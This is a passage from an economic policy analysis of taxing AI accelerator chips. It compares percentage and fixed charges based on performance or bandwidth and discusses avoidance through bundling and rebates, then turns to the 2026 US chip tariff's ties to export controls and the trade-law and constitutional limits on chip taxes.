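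| Tax | Today | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of price | $6,000 (20%) | $8,640 (20%) | $14,930 (20%) |
| $6,000 per chip | $6,000 (20%) | $6,000 (14%) | $6,000 (8%) |
| $0.375 per unit of TPP | $6,000 (20%) | $18,170 (42%) | $95,700 (128%) |
| $1.50 per GB/s of bandwidth | $6,000 (20%) | $15,000 (35%) | $59,290 (79%) |

The TPP percentages depend only on how fast TPP per dollar grows. Slower growth would lower them, but a different path for chip prices would not change them. In an older set of GPUs in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. At that pace, the TPP charge would reach 82 percent of the price after five years.

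The newest chips are already near these levels. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge large cloud companies $55,000 for each Rubin GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Rubin performs about 35,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 140,000. It would therefore owe $52,500 in tax, or 95 percent of its expected price.

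### Indexing and who would do it

A percentage tax keeps up with prices automatically, while a fixed charge needs an index, a published number that the government uses to adjust it. Australia used to tie its tobacco excise to inflation and since 2014 has tied it to average weekly earnings, with two adjustments a year, according to Tobacco in Australia's *Theories of demand*.

Indexing the charges to inflation would work poorly for chips. At 3 percent inflation, the $6,000 per-chip charge would rise to about $6,960 after five years, still only 9 percent of the projected price. Indexing would also increase the TPP charge, which is already rising too fast.

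Congress would instead have to cut the TPP charge each year to match the gain in TPP per dollar. At 45 percent growth, the charge would fall from 37.5 cents to about 26 cents after one year and 6 cents after five. Congress could write the cuts into the law in advance, but it would have to guess the pace. If it planned for Epoch's central estimate and actual growth was at the low or high end of the confidence interval, the tax after five years would be 13 or 34 percent of the price, respectively, instead of 20.

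An annual index based on recent sales would correct such errors, but with a delay. Epoch found that TPP per dollar grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the index lagged a doubling by one year, a tax equivalent to 20 percent of a chip's price would rise to 40 percent before the rate was corrected.

The agency that set the index would make decisions affecting a lot of money. By Epoch AI's figures, buyers worldwide spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. At that pace, an error of one percentage point in the effective rate would change revenue by $2.4 billion a year if the tax covered all those sales. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) suggest that an independent commission keep the standard rates of a token tax up to date, an idea they borrow from Norway's "norm" taxes.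 A chip tax could use a similar commission, but it may be better for the Treasury to set the index using a formula that Congress fixes in advance. The Treasury could require sellers to report the price and TPP of every model on their tax returns. Outsiders could check the index against the public databases of sales and hardware in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, although Epoch has to estimate many prices and uses a single representative price for most chips.

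Even a perfect index would equalize the tax only on average. A charge equal to 20 percent of the average price in late 2025 would have been about 9 percent of the price of an H100 and 51 percent of what Google paid for its sixth-generation TPU. Google's figure is high partly because Epoch counts only what Google pays its suppliers.

TPP is also an imperfect guide to what a chip is worth to its owner. Irwin and colleagues make a related objection to taxing computation, which is that if better software halves the operations needed to write the same text, the tax halves even though the text is worth as much as before. Hardware can also improve in ways that TPP doesn't measure. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports five times as much measured performance per dollar from a Rubin system as from the GB200 system when running one language model. TPP per dollar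 rose only about 2.4 times between the two chips.

A government that wants steady revenue should index the tax, but one that wants to discourage computing itself has less reason to, because a unit of computing power does not become less harmful when it becomes cheaper.

### Barzel and the untaxed parts of a chip

In 1976 the economist Yoram Barzel argued that a fixed charge taxes only the attribute it counts, so buyers shift toward attributes it leaves out. Nesbit (2018), in *Excise Taxation and Product Quality Substitution*, illustrates this with a $10 tax on each bottle of wine. The tax doubles the price of a $10 bottle but raises the price of a $40 bottle by only a quarter. Some people buy less wine, and some who still buy it choose a better bottle. A percentage tax doesn't give them this reason to switch.

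A per-chip charge would favor expensive chips in the same way. The successor in the example costs 1.5 times as much as the old chip before tax, and 1.42 times as much with $6,000 added to each. Makers would also have a reason to put more silicon into each taxable unit, and the law would have to define that unit. Each Rubin GPU is a package containing two large processor dies. Nvidia once planned to call a Rubin rack the NVL144, counting the dies, but now calls it the NVL72, counting the packages. A $6,000 charge would add $432,000 more per rack if it applied to each die instead of each package.

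A TPP charge would not tax memory. The H100 and H200 have the same processor, but the H200 has six memory stacks of a more advanced type, compared with the H100's five, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Both chips would owe about $6,000, even though the H200 runs AI models faster.

The gap is much wider for the H20, which Nvidia built to fit the export limits. The tax on it would be $888. Yet Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported that one of Nvidia's chips for China, presumably the H20, was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. Buyers who only run models would have good reason to want more chips like it.

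A bandwidth charge has the opposite weakness, because it undertaxes computing power. At $1.50 per GB/s, the H20 would owe $6,000 and the far more powerful H100 about $5,000. The charge would also favor designs like Nvidia's Rubin CPX, which *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) describes as a chip for the stage at which a model reads its prompt, with plenty of computing power and comparatively little bandwidth. Taxing both attributes would leave fewer gaps, but memory capacity and the connections between chips would still go untaxed.

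How strongly buyers would respond is hard to predict. Nesbit cites a 2003 model by Razzolini, Shughart and Tollison in which a fixed charge reliably favors the better product only under perfect competition and constant costs, and the AI chip market has neither. Barzel's broader point about untaxed attributes seems more likely to apply to chips, since Nvidia has already redesigned products to stay within the export limits.

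### Sellers with market power

In a competitive market for identical goods, a percentage tax and a fixed tax that raise the same amount per unit have the same effect. In 1953 the economists Daniel Suits and Richard Musgrave showed that this isn't true of a monopoly. Blackorby and Murty (2008), in *Unit Versus Ad Valorem Taxes*, restate their result. A monopolist will choose the same output, and buyers will pay the same price, under either tax if

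fixed tax per unit = percentage rate × marginal cost

A monopolist charges more than marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, so the percentage tax raises more money than the matching fixed tax.

Suppose a chip costs $7,500 to make, and under a 20 percent tax the monopolist's most profitable price is $36,000 including tax. The government gets $6,000 and the seller gets $30,000, of which $22,500 is profit. A fixed tax of $1,500 per chip would lead to the same price but leave the seller with a profit of $27,000. Compared with that fixed tax, the percentage tax moves $4,500 per chip from the seller to the government without raising the price. A fixed tax of $6,000 would raise the price above $36,000, because it adds the full $6,000 to the cost of supplying each extra chip. Under a percentage tax, the government takes part of any price increase, so the seller gains less from charging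 more.

Few industries are pure monopolies. In *The Comparison Between Ad Valorem and Specific Taxation under Imperfect Competition*, Delipalla and Keen (1991) modelled markets with a few competing sellers. They also found that relying mainly on percentage taxes rather than fixed ones gives lower prices and higher revenue, and lower profits if new companies cannot enter. A later paper with the same main title provides some evidence from real markets. It used European data and found that fixed taxes raised cigarette prices significantly more than percentage taxes did.

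The revenue result should also hold for merchant chips, and the effect could be large because Nvidia's prices are so far above its production costs. The price result may not hold until the chip shortage ends. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that TSMC cannot make chips fast enough to meet demand. While the shortage limits sales, Nvidia can already charge whatever clears the market, so the buyer's price may not change much under either kind of tax.

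It is less clear that a percentage tax is better for society overall. Delipalla and Keen themselves found a weaker case for it when sellers can vary quality, in *Product Quality and the Optimal Structure of Commodity Taxes* (2006). *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Structures with Love-of-Variety Preferences* goes further and suggests that governments consider fixed taxes where products differ substantially, as AI chips do. Kotsogiannis and Serfes (2010) show that uncertainty about companies' costs can also reverse the usual ranking of percentage taxes above fixed ones. That matters while memory prices are swinging. Fortune reports that many Nvidia servers will cost over 15 percent more in early 2027, mainly because of memory. If the price of the $30,000 chip rose by 15 percent, the percentage tax on it would rise by $900, even though its computing power had not changed.

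### Bundles, rebates and shares

A percentage tax gives companies a reason to state a lower price for the chip. Nvidia sells Rubin GPUs in racks with processors, networking, memory and cooling, and Morgan Stanley puts the price of a rack at $7.8 million. The 72 GPUs account for almost $4 million of that, so a 20 percent tax on them would be about $792,000. If Nvidia moved $10,000 of each GPU's stated price to the networking, the customer would pay the same total before tax, but the tax would fall by $144,000.

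An auditor would struggle to prove that the new prices were false. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* puts the GPUs in the previous rack at about $2.5 million, or roughly 62 percent of its $4 million price. GPUs make up 51 percent of the Rubin rack's price. Costlier memory and other parts could explain the whole drop, but tax avoidance could produce a similar one. Outside estimates of the Rubin rack's price also differ. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports a figure 17 percent above Morgan Stanley's.

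Taxing the whole rack would remove the incentive to shift prices between its parts, but customers could still lower the tax by buying some parts elsewhere. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell!* (2026) says the price could fall to about $6.7 million if cloud companies bought the memory modules themselves. A 20 percent tax on the rack would then fall by $220,000, unless the law counted parts that the customer supplied.

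Charges for software and service are easier to move out of a chip's taxable price because they have no obvious production cost. Under a 20% tax, a seller could charge $25,000 for a $30,000 chip and $5,000 for a support contract, saving $1,000 in tax. Congress could tax any contract required to buy the chip, but sellers might then make the contract optional and give a discount to everyone who signed it.

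Rebates can make the invoice price of a chip higher or lower than its real price. If a customer pays $30,000 per chip and later gets $5,000 back for buying in volume, the real price is $25,000, and the government should refund $1,000 of the tax. But the seller could instead charge $25,000 for the chip at the start and cancel a $5,000 rebate on networking equipment. The customer would pay the same in total, but the government would see only the lower chip price.

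Share deals are harder to value. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depend partly on how many AMD chips OpenAI deploys. If those rights are worth $6,000 per chip, a chip with a $30,000 invoice effectively costs OpenAI $24,000. A tax would encourage chipmakers to accept customers' shares as part of the payment, for example taking $20,000 in cash and $10,000 in shares and paying tax only on the cash. The law could count the shares as part of the price, but shares in a private AI company have no daily market value. A chipmaker could also hide a discount by overpaying for a customer's shares while selling it chips at full price.

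Fixed charges avoid these problems because they don't depend on the price, though a seller could avoid some of a TPP charge by shipping chips with part of their computing power switched off and selling an upgrade later. Adding a minimum to a percentage tax would provide some of the same protection. If the tax were 20 percent of the price or $0.15 per unit of TPP, whichever is higher, the tax on the old chip would be at least $2,400, so declaring a price below $12,000 would not reduce it further. The minimum would also need indexing, because at the current rate of progress it would exceed the 20 percent tax on an honestly priced new chip in about two and a half years.

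## The US chip tariff of 2026 and its link to export controls

The 25 percent tariff of January 2026 gives the US government a share of what Nvidia and AMD earn from selling certain AI chips to China. The tariff depends on export controls, because chips bound for China enter the United States only to meet a condition of their export licenses.

### From 15 percent to 25 percent

The tariff combines two policies that began separately. On April 1, 2025, the Commerce Department opened an investigation of semiconductor imports under Section 232, which lets the president restrict or tax imports that threaten national security. The same month, the government began requiring export licenses for Nvidia's H20 chip.

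In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. No published rule required the payment, as Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors later that month (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia then estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if political problems were resolved. It sold about $50 million, according to VectorShift, a site that summarizes earnings calls. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion (NVIDIA, *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). The government's share of the H20 sales would have been about $7.5 million, and it is unclear whether Nvidia paid it.

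In December, President Trump wrote on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that 25 percent of the sales would go to the United States. This raised both the government's share of sales and the quality of the chips Nvidia could sell there. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20.

The Commerce Department finished its Section 232 report on December 22. It found that the United States made too few chips to meet its own needs and that relying on foreign suppliers threatened national security. It recommended a narrow tariff first and broader ones after trade negotiations. On January 13, 2026, the department released a rule that ended the presumption that it would refuse licenses to sell H200-class chips to China. The president signed the tariff the next day, and both measures took effect on January 15.

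The government therefore used a finding about weak American chipmaking to justify a charge on foreign-made chips headed for China. The charge does little to encourage American factories. The government collects it at import, which was probably legally safer than a fee on exports because the Constitution forbids export taxes.

### An H200's route through the United States

Suppose an importer declares an H200 at $30,000. The chip reaches a Chinese customer in five steps:

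1. **Manufacture.** TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan, where a packager joins it to its memory.
2. **License application.** Nvidia applies for an export license. It describes the chip's performance, the customer's security procedures and certain remote users. It also certifies that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
3. **Import.** The chip enters the United States, and the importer pays $7,500 in duty.
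4. **Testing.** An independent American laboratory checks that the chip performs as Nvidia stated.
5. **Export.** The chip leaves for China under the license, and the government keeps the $7,500.

Customs usually refunds most of the duty on imported goods that are later exported, a refund known as drawback. White & Case note that the proclamation rules out drawback, which could otherwise have returned nearly the whole charge to the exporter.

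Importers can also bring goods into foreign trade zones, areas inside the country where they normally owe no duty until the goods enter the American market. This applies to chips too, which keep the tariff classification they had on arrival. Importers might therefore owe nothing on a chip tested in a zone and shipped straight to China. The government could prevent this by refusing a license to any exporter that used this route.

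The licensing rule also covers more chips than the tariff. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the rule applies to chips at or below the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's older H100 qualifies, but its memory is too slow for the tariff to apply. Nvidia could therefore apply to sell H100s to China without owing the 25 percent tariff. Here too, the government can protect the revenue only through its power to refuse a license.

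The tariff also applies to chips that pass through the United States on their way to countries other than China. A distributor that imports H200s into the United States before selling them to a customer in Germany owes it, but one that ships them directly from Taiwan to Germany does not.

### Small sales and an unknown amount of duty

Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, said in mid-July that H200 shipments to China had started in very limited numbers, according to 财新网's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). By late August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to people familiar with the matter cited in 快科技's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). The US government had approved up to 100,000 for each Chinese company but was releasing only small batches.

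Nvidia's China sales of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, then grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress, by then interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company was no longer shipping them to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Even in that quarter, China accounted for only about 2 percent of Nvidia's reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue.

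Nvidia did not say how many chips it had sold. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. The real number may be lower, since Nvidia also sells Hopper chips in boards and servers that cost more per chip.

Neither Nvidia nor the government appears to have published the amount of duty collected. If customs applied the 25 percent to the price Chinese customers paid, the duty on the quarter's sales would have been $600 million. But customs normally taxes the price in the sale that brings goods into the country, and Nvidia may have imported chips it had bought from its manufacturers. If Nvidia declared only its production costs, the duty would have been about $150 million, since those costs are about a quarter of the selling price at the 75 percent margin that Epoch AI uses.

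In the previous quarter, H200 sales to China were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue, so the duty on them could not have exceeded about $223 million. Any AMD sales of the MI325X would add to these amounts.

### Exemptions for American users

The tariff exempts seven kinds of use. The hard cases in the table are illustrations rather than real disputes.

| Customs code | Exempt use | Possible hard case |
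|---|---|---|
| 9903.79.03 | US data centers | A site that is too small now but plans to expand |
| 9903.79.04 | Repairs and replacements in the US | A spare chip that the owner later sells |
| 9903.79.05 | Research and development in the US | A laboratory that also trains a commercial model |
| 9903.79.06 | US startups | A startup that a large cloud company buys |
| 9903.79.07 | Consumer electronics outside US data centers | A workstation whose owner rents out its spare computing time |
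| 9903.79.08 | Civil industry outside US data centers | A factory server that also runs the company's chatbot |
| 9903.79.09 | US public sector | A contractor that serves both agencies and private clients |

Importers must declare whether their goods are taxable, fall outside the technical limits, or qualify for one of the seven exemptions. The government did not initially specify how to prove an exemption, so an importer would be wise to keep the purchase order, the delivery address and a statement from the buyer. The Commerce Secretary can add further exemptions for imports that strengthen the American technology supply chain.

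The data center exemption covers only facilities with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, AI inference, simulation or making synthetic data, according to Mayer Brown. If each H200 and its supporting equipment use 1.4 kilowatts (an illustrative figure), 100 megawatts can power about 71,000 of them, worth $2.1 billion. A regional cloud company with 5,000 H200s would not qualify and might not fit any other exemption. If none applied, it would owe $37.5 million, while the largest cloud companies would pay nothing on the same chip.

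Probably few companies have faced this problem, because most large buyers want newer chips that exceed the tariff's limits. A 25 percent tariff on all $143.2 billion of the processing units that Hsiao counted in the first half of 2026 would have raised $35.8 billion. But chips such as AMD's MI355X are too fast to fall under the tariff and would not be taxed even if the exemption ended. To tax the AI buildout, the government would have to both end the exemption and widen the list of taxed chips.

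### The planned second phase

According to the proclamation published in the Federal Register, the Commerce Secretary recommended much broader tariffs on semiconductors, at a "significant" rate, once trade negotiations ended, along with relief for companies that invest in American chip production.

The proclamation required officials to report on the negotiations by April 14, 2026, and the Commerce Secretary to report on the market for chips used in American data centers by July 1, according to JD Supra's *The Continued Utilization of Tariffs to Control the Semiconductor Industry*. The second report could lead the president to change the tariff. The Next Web reported on August 27 that the government still had not published that report, so data center companies were planning around an exemption that might not last.

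At about the same time, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* said that the government might end the exemption. Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* reported that companies might earn tariff relief by investing in American chipmaking. On September 2, Lutnick said that companies that did not produce in the United States should expect tariffs, according to Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026).

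The exemption was still under review on October 23, when CCIA, the trade group whose members would pay much of the tariff, asked the government to keep it in any second phase. CCIA also wanted the government to extend the exemption to all data center equipment and remove the 100-megawatt minimum. As of early December, the government did not appear to have announced a second phase.

The planned relief could exempt most AI chips. In January, the United States and Taiwan announced a deal that included $250 billion in direct investment by Taiwanese companies. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the deal promised better treatment under Section 232 in return for verified increases in American production capacity. In July, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that TSMC had raised its planned American investment to $265 billion (*Trump Administration Secures an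 Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, 2026). If that investment earned relief for every chip TSMC makes, the second phase would raise little revenue from AI accelerators.

A limited amount of relief would create a different problem, because the company that builds the factory usually does not import the chip. TSMC might earn an allowance of a million duty-free chips, while server makers and cloud companies owed the tariff. Someone would then have to decide which importers could use the allowance. If TSMC decided, it could favor its largest customers or charge more for chips that came with relief.

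The Section 301 tariffs that the government proposed in November are separate from the second phase. The Office of the US Trade Representative found on November 25 that 14 economies had policies on manufacturing capacity that burdened American commerce (USTR 2026). The proposed maximum rates are 15 percent for Taiwan and South Korea and 18 percent for Malaysia, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). USTR had not yet made a finding on Mexico, which supplies many of America's servers. None of the tariffs was in effect on December 3.

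The proposal exempts Taiwanese servers and chips through a list that 羅 explains is for raw materials, goods whose taxation could hurt the wider economy, and goods the United States would struggle to buy elsewhere. It also exempts goods already covered by Section 232 tariffs. USTR has kept a 25 percent rate for Taiwan as an alternative and will begin hearings on January 25, 2027.

The government could still tax AI servers under Section 232 despite this list. But the list shows that officials recognize the cost of taxing equipment with few other suppliers. CCIA similarly argues that a tariff meant for industries with too much capacity makes no sense for AI hardware, which is in short supply.

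### How this differs from an excise

Unlike an excise, the tariff does not apply to domestic production. A company that made an H200 entirely in Arizona could send the chip to an American laboratory for testing and then to China without owing any duty. The second phase would use the tariff to encourage companies to move production to the United States, so falling revenue could mean the policy was working. A government that relied on a tariff for steady funding would need to keep raising the rate or taxing more goods.

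A tariff is also much easier to change than an excise tax. The Section 232 investigation took almost nine months, but the tariff took effect the day after the president signed it. The president could expand it with another proclamation, without a vote in Congress. The president can also set different rates for different countries or reward companies for promises to invest. Congress would have to write such provisions into an excise law, and the president usually could not change them alone.

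Speed helps with a product that changes as fast as AI chips, because an outdated technical limit could be corrected within weeks. But it also makes costs hard to predict. A cloud company may order servers a year before they arrive, and a 25 percent tariff announced in the meantime would add $7,500 to each $30,000 chip. Congress can also change an excise tax, but it usually debates a tax for months, which gives buyers more warning.

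### Shared definitions and records

Export controls and a chip excise need much of the same information. License applicants already report a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed, and the laboratory checks its performance. A tax office could use the laboratory's results instead of commissioning its own tests.

The rule for sales to China also requires a record of domestic sales that could help check excise tax returns. License applicants must show that the total computing power of a product they export to China and Macau is less than 50 percent of what they have shipped to American customers for use in the United States. A company that has shipped 200,000 H200s to those customers would have to keep its exports to China and Macau below 100,000. It has a reason to report as many American sales as possible when it applies for a license and as few as possible when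 it files an excise return. Comparing the two figures would reveal any discrepancy, but Congress would probably have to authorize the comparison because both tax returns and license applications are confidential.

Sharing definitions is riskier than sharing records. Officials might raise the export threshold because a chip is now too weak to threaten national security, but an excise meant to raise money or cover electricity costs might still need to include that chip. If the tax law copied the current export threshold, officials would exempt more chips from the tax every time they relaxed the control. Congress could use the same formula for TPP but set the tax threshold separately.

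Any excise should also keep tax receipts distinct from license approval, because a buyer might mistake a receipt for legal permission to export the chip. The receipt would show only that someone paid the tax, so customs would still need to check the license.

### Smuggling and Chinese chipmakers

A charge on legal exports can make smuggling more attractive. Suppose an H200 costs $30,000 in a third country and $37,500 in China through the legal route, with the seller passing on the full duty. A smuggler who can move the chip for $5,000 can sell it for $35,000 and undercut the legal price. Without the duty, the smuggler's price would be $5,000 above the legal one.

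The tariff can affect smuggling only where a legal route exists. The January rule did not relax the licensing policy for chips more powerful than H200-class models, so smugglers of those chips have no legal competitors for the tariff to affect. Even for the H200, a buyer that cannot pass the security checks may pay a smuggler more than the legal price. Nvidia's halt in November also closed the main legal source, at least for now. The tariff probably has a much smaller effect on smuggling than the controls themselves.

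Tariff revenue could help fund the enforcement of export controls. Congress planned to give the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them, at least $10 million in fiscal 2026 to enforce its restrictions on advanced chips. The duty on one quarter of Nvidia's sales to China was probably 15 to 60 times that. But the revenue goes to the Treasury, so the agency does not automatically receive any of it.

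A 10 percent domestic chip excise would add $3,000 to the cost of an H200 bought in Texas but nothing to one bought in Malaysia, so it would push smugglers slightly toward foreign suppliers. If exporters could claim refunds, they would have to say where each chip went, and inspectors could use serial numbers to check. A smuggler could lie to get the refund, but the false claim would leave a new record.

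The tariff can also help Chinese chipmakers. Suppose Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, offers equal performance for $34,000. A Chinese company would choose an H200 at $30,000 but not one at $37,500. The duty would then protect Huawei from American competition even though the Chinese government had imposed no tariff. Nvidia could avoid losing the sale by keeping the price at $30,000 and paying the duty itself. If the chip cost $7,500 to make, Nvidia would still earn $15,000 on each one, compared with $22,500 without the duty.

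Sales are weak evidence of how Chinese buyers respond to price, because the Chinese government discouraged purchases. Mayer Brown cites reports from January that Chinese customs had stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies to buy them only when necessary. The H20 also sold poorly in 2025, when the charge was 15 percent. VectorShift attributes that to political problems and stronger competition within China.

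Whether helping Chinese chipmakers is a drawback depends on the purpose of the controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, argued in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On that view, a tax that drives buyers to Huawei is harmful. Officials who mainly want to limit China's computing power might welcome the higher price, but that goal would better justify refusing the license.

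### When the government profits from a license

Under export controls, officials judge whether a sale endangers national security. The 25 percent charge gives the government a financial reason to approve the sale. A license for 100,000 H200s at $30,000 each could bring in $750 million, while the harm to security may be uncertain and take years to appear.

The amounts collected so far are too small to matter much to the federal budget. Even if Nvidia had continued selling $2.4 billion a quarter and paid duty on the full price, the government would have received $2.4 billion a year. The temptation to allow exports for the revenue could grow if China bought more. Huang once put the potential Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, which would produce up to $12.5 billion in duty. Political leaders may also value the payments beyond their size because they can announce them.

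There is little evidence that revenue has driven licensing decisions. Reuters reports that the looser policy for the H200 followed months of lobbying by Huang and a summit between the American and Chinese presidents. Either could explain the decision without the 25 percent. The government also released chips in small batches and tightened other export rules in November, which cost it potential revenue. Those decisions suggest that revenue does not always determine policy, but they do not rule out that it had some influence.

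Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's discretion. The AI Overwatch Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would require the government to notify Congress 30 days before licensing exports of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. The GAIN AI Act would require chip companies to offer their products to American buyers first. Neither bill would remove the financial incentive, though advance notice would give critics time to challenge a license.

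A chip excise with refunds for exports would avoid that incentive because the government would keep no tax on chips sold abroad. It could even create a weak incentive to refuse export licenses. If officials refused a license and the seller found an American buyer for the same $30,000 chip, a 10 percent excise would bring in $3,000.

With refunds, however, the Chinese buyer would pay $30,000 for a chip that cost an American buyer up to $33,000. Congress could refuse refunds on sales to China, but the excise would then look more like an export tax, which the Constitution forbids.

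## Limits set by trade law and the US Constitution

Trade treaties restrict tariffs on AI chips much more than they restrict excises that also cover domestic chips. In the United States, however, the president can impose some tariffs alone, while an excise needs an act of Congress. The Constitution also bars Congress from taxing exports.

### Zero duties on computers and chips

In 1996 the United States, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, the European Communities and other governments agreed to cut their tariffs on computers and chips to zero, keep them there, and drop other charges on these imports. They did so in the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996), usually called the Information Technology Agreement. The WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* page from 2020 counts 82 participants with about 97 percent of world trade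 in such products. The zero duties apply to goods from every WTO member, including those that never signed, as the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Information Technology Agreement* explains.

The agreement covers all the main customs codes for AI hardware, including the three in the 2026 tariff (8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30) and heading 8542 for unmounted chips. A March customs ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), classified an Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs under 8471.50, where the ordinary duty is zero. In January, *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (Wang, 2026) classified an Nvidia board for cryptocurrency mining under 8473.30. The government had argued for 8543.90, which is part of a heading that the 1996 list covers only partly.

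Neither decision protects an importer from additional tariffs. The mining boards came from China, so their importer had paid an extra 25 percent, and the court let that charge stand. A factory in Mexico assembled the rack, which qualified for preferential treatment under the North American trade agreement. But customs considered it Taiwanese for additional tariffs because the trays that hold the processors came from Taiwan. An excise would not depend on a rack's origin, so customs would not have to determine it.

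### Why an excise is easier to defend

The 25 percent chip tariff exceeds the promised rate of zero, so the United States needs an exception to justify it. It could justify an excise under the ordinary rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. Article II:2(a), reproduced in the WTO's *Article II Schedules of Concessions*, lets a government charge an import the equivalent of an internal tax on a similar domestic product, or on something used to make the import. Article III:2 forbids internal taxes on imports "in excess of those applied, directly or indirectly, to like domestic products." A 10 percent excise could therefore cost an importer $3,000 on a $30,000 chip, as long as a manufacturer making the same chip in Arizona also owed $3,000.

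A charge on imports alone has no such protection. *U.S. Custom User Fee Levy Held GATT-Illegal* (Raghavan, 1987) reported that a panel ruled against a US customs fee set as a percentage of import value because the fee exceeded the cost of customs services.

The closest precedent for a chip excise is the ruling on the Superfund chemical taxes, GATT's *United States* (1987). Canada, Mexico and the European Economic Community complained that the United States taxed imported petroleum products at 11.7 cents a barrel but domestic crude oil at 8.2 cents. The United States replied that the difference was trivial, estimating that the extra 3.5 cents reduced demand by about 900 barrels a day in a market of 16.4 million. The panel declined to consider those figures. It held that Article III:2 protects the terms on which imports compete, regardless of the effect on trade volume. Even a tiny extra tax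 on imports therefore breaks the rule.

The panel was more favorable to the tax on imported products made from taxed chemicals. The EEC objected that the revenue paid for cleaning up American pollution, which foreign factories had not caused. The panel answered that a government may extend a product tax to imports regardless of the tax's purpose. Congress could therefore spend the revenue from a chip excise on power lines or AI oversight without losing the right to tax imported chips.

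The treaty's drafters explained "equivalent" with the example of perfume. If a country taxes perfume because it contains alcohol, the charge must reflect the value of the alcohol, not of the whole perfume. Similarly, a 10 percent excise on the $50,000 server from Mexico could apply to the $30,000 accelerator inside but not to the rest of the machine. In a 2008 case against India, the WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, confirmed that comparing a border charge with an internal tax must include comparing their amounts.

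Trade rules make it risky to charge importers who declare nothing a high fallback rate on the whole server. The 1987 GATT panel found that a similar Superfund penalty, then 5 percent, would break the rules if the United States ever applied it. The provision survived only because the Treasury could substitute a rate based on the usual way of making each product. A chip excise law could let the Treasury presume that a server contains the accelerators normally sold in that model, and set the same fines for false returns by importers and domestic sellers.

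Requiring importers to pay the tax earlier than domestic sellers could also violate trade law. If customs collected $3,000 before releasing a chip and a domestic seller could wait three months to pay, the importer would lose about $60 in interest at 8 percent a year. In 2000 a WTO panel ruled against Argentina partly because its importers had to prepay more tax than domestic buyers and lost interest on the money. Congress could avoid such a dispute by giving importers who post a financial guarantee the same deadline as domestic sellers.

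Trading partners could challenge the chip tax before it began. The 1987 panel reviewed the tax on imported substances about a year and a half before it was due to start, because companies were already making investment decisions that the tax could affect. The United States accepted the ruling the next year and promised to change its law or offer compensation, according to SUNS's *U.S. to Accept Panel Rulings on User Fees and Superfund* (1988).

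### Exempting companies with American factories

Suppose Congress exempts chips from any foundry with a factory in the United States. A foundry with a plant in Arizona owes nothing, even on the chips it makes in Asia. If a Japanese foundry without an American plant makes an equivalent chip, the importer owes $3,000. The imported chip bears more tax than the one made in Arizona, which GATT Article III:2 forbids.

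The government probably could not defend the exemption by arguing that it depends on a company's investments and not on where the company made the chip, so some imports also qualify. In 1992 a GATT panel ruled against an American tax break for small domestic brewers, reasoning that beer from a large brewery is not a different product from beer from a small one. By the same reasoning, a chip is not a different product because its maker owns a factory in Arizona. The exemption might also break the rule against favoring one trading partner over another, since most of the benefit would go to countries whose companies had invested in the United States.

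Congress could tax every chip and subsidize American factories instead of exempting American-made chips from the tax. GATT allows subsidies that go only to domestic producers, even when an internal tax funds them. Other countries could still challenge subsidies that harmed their industries, but this approach would carry much less legal risk than the exemption.

### The security exception and weak enforcement

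GATT's Article XXI lets a country take measures "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations." The United States has long held that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies.

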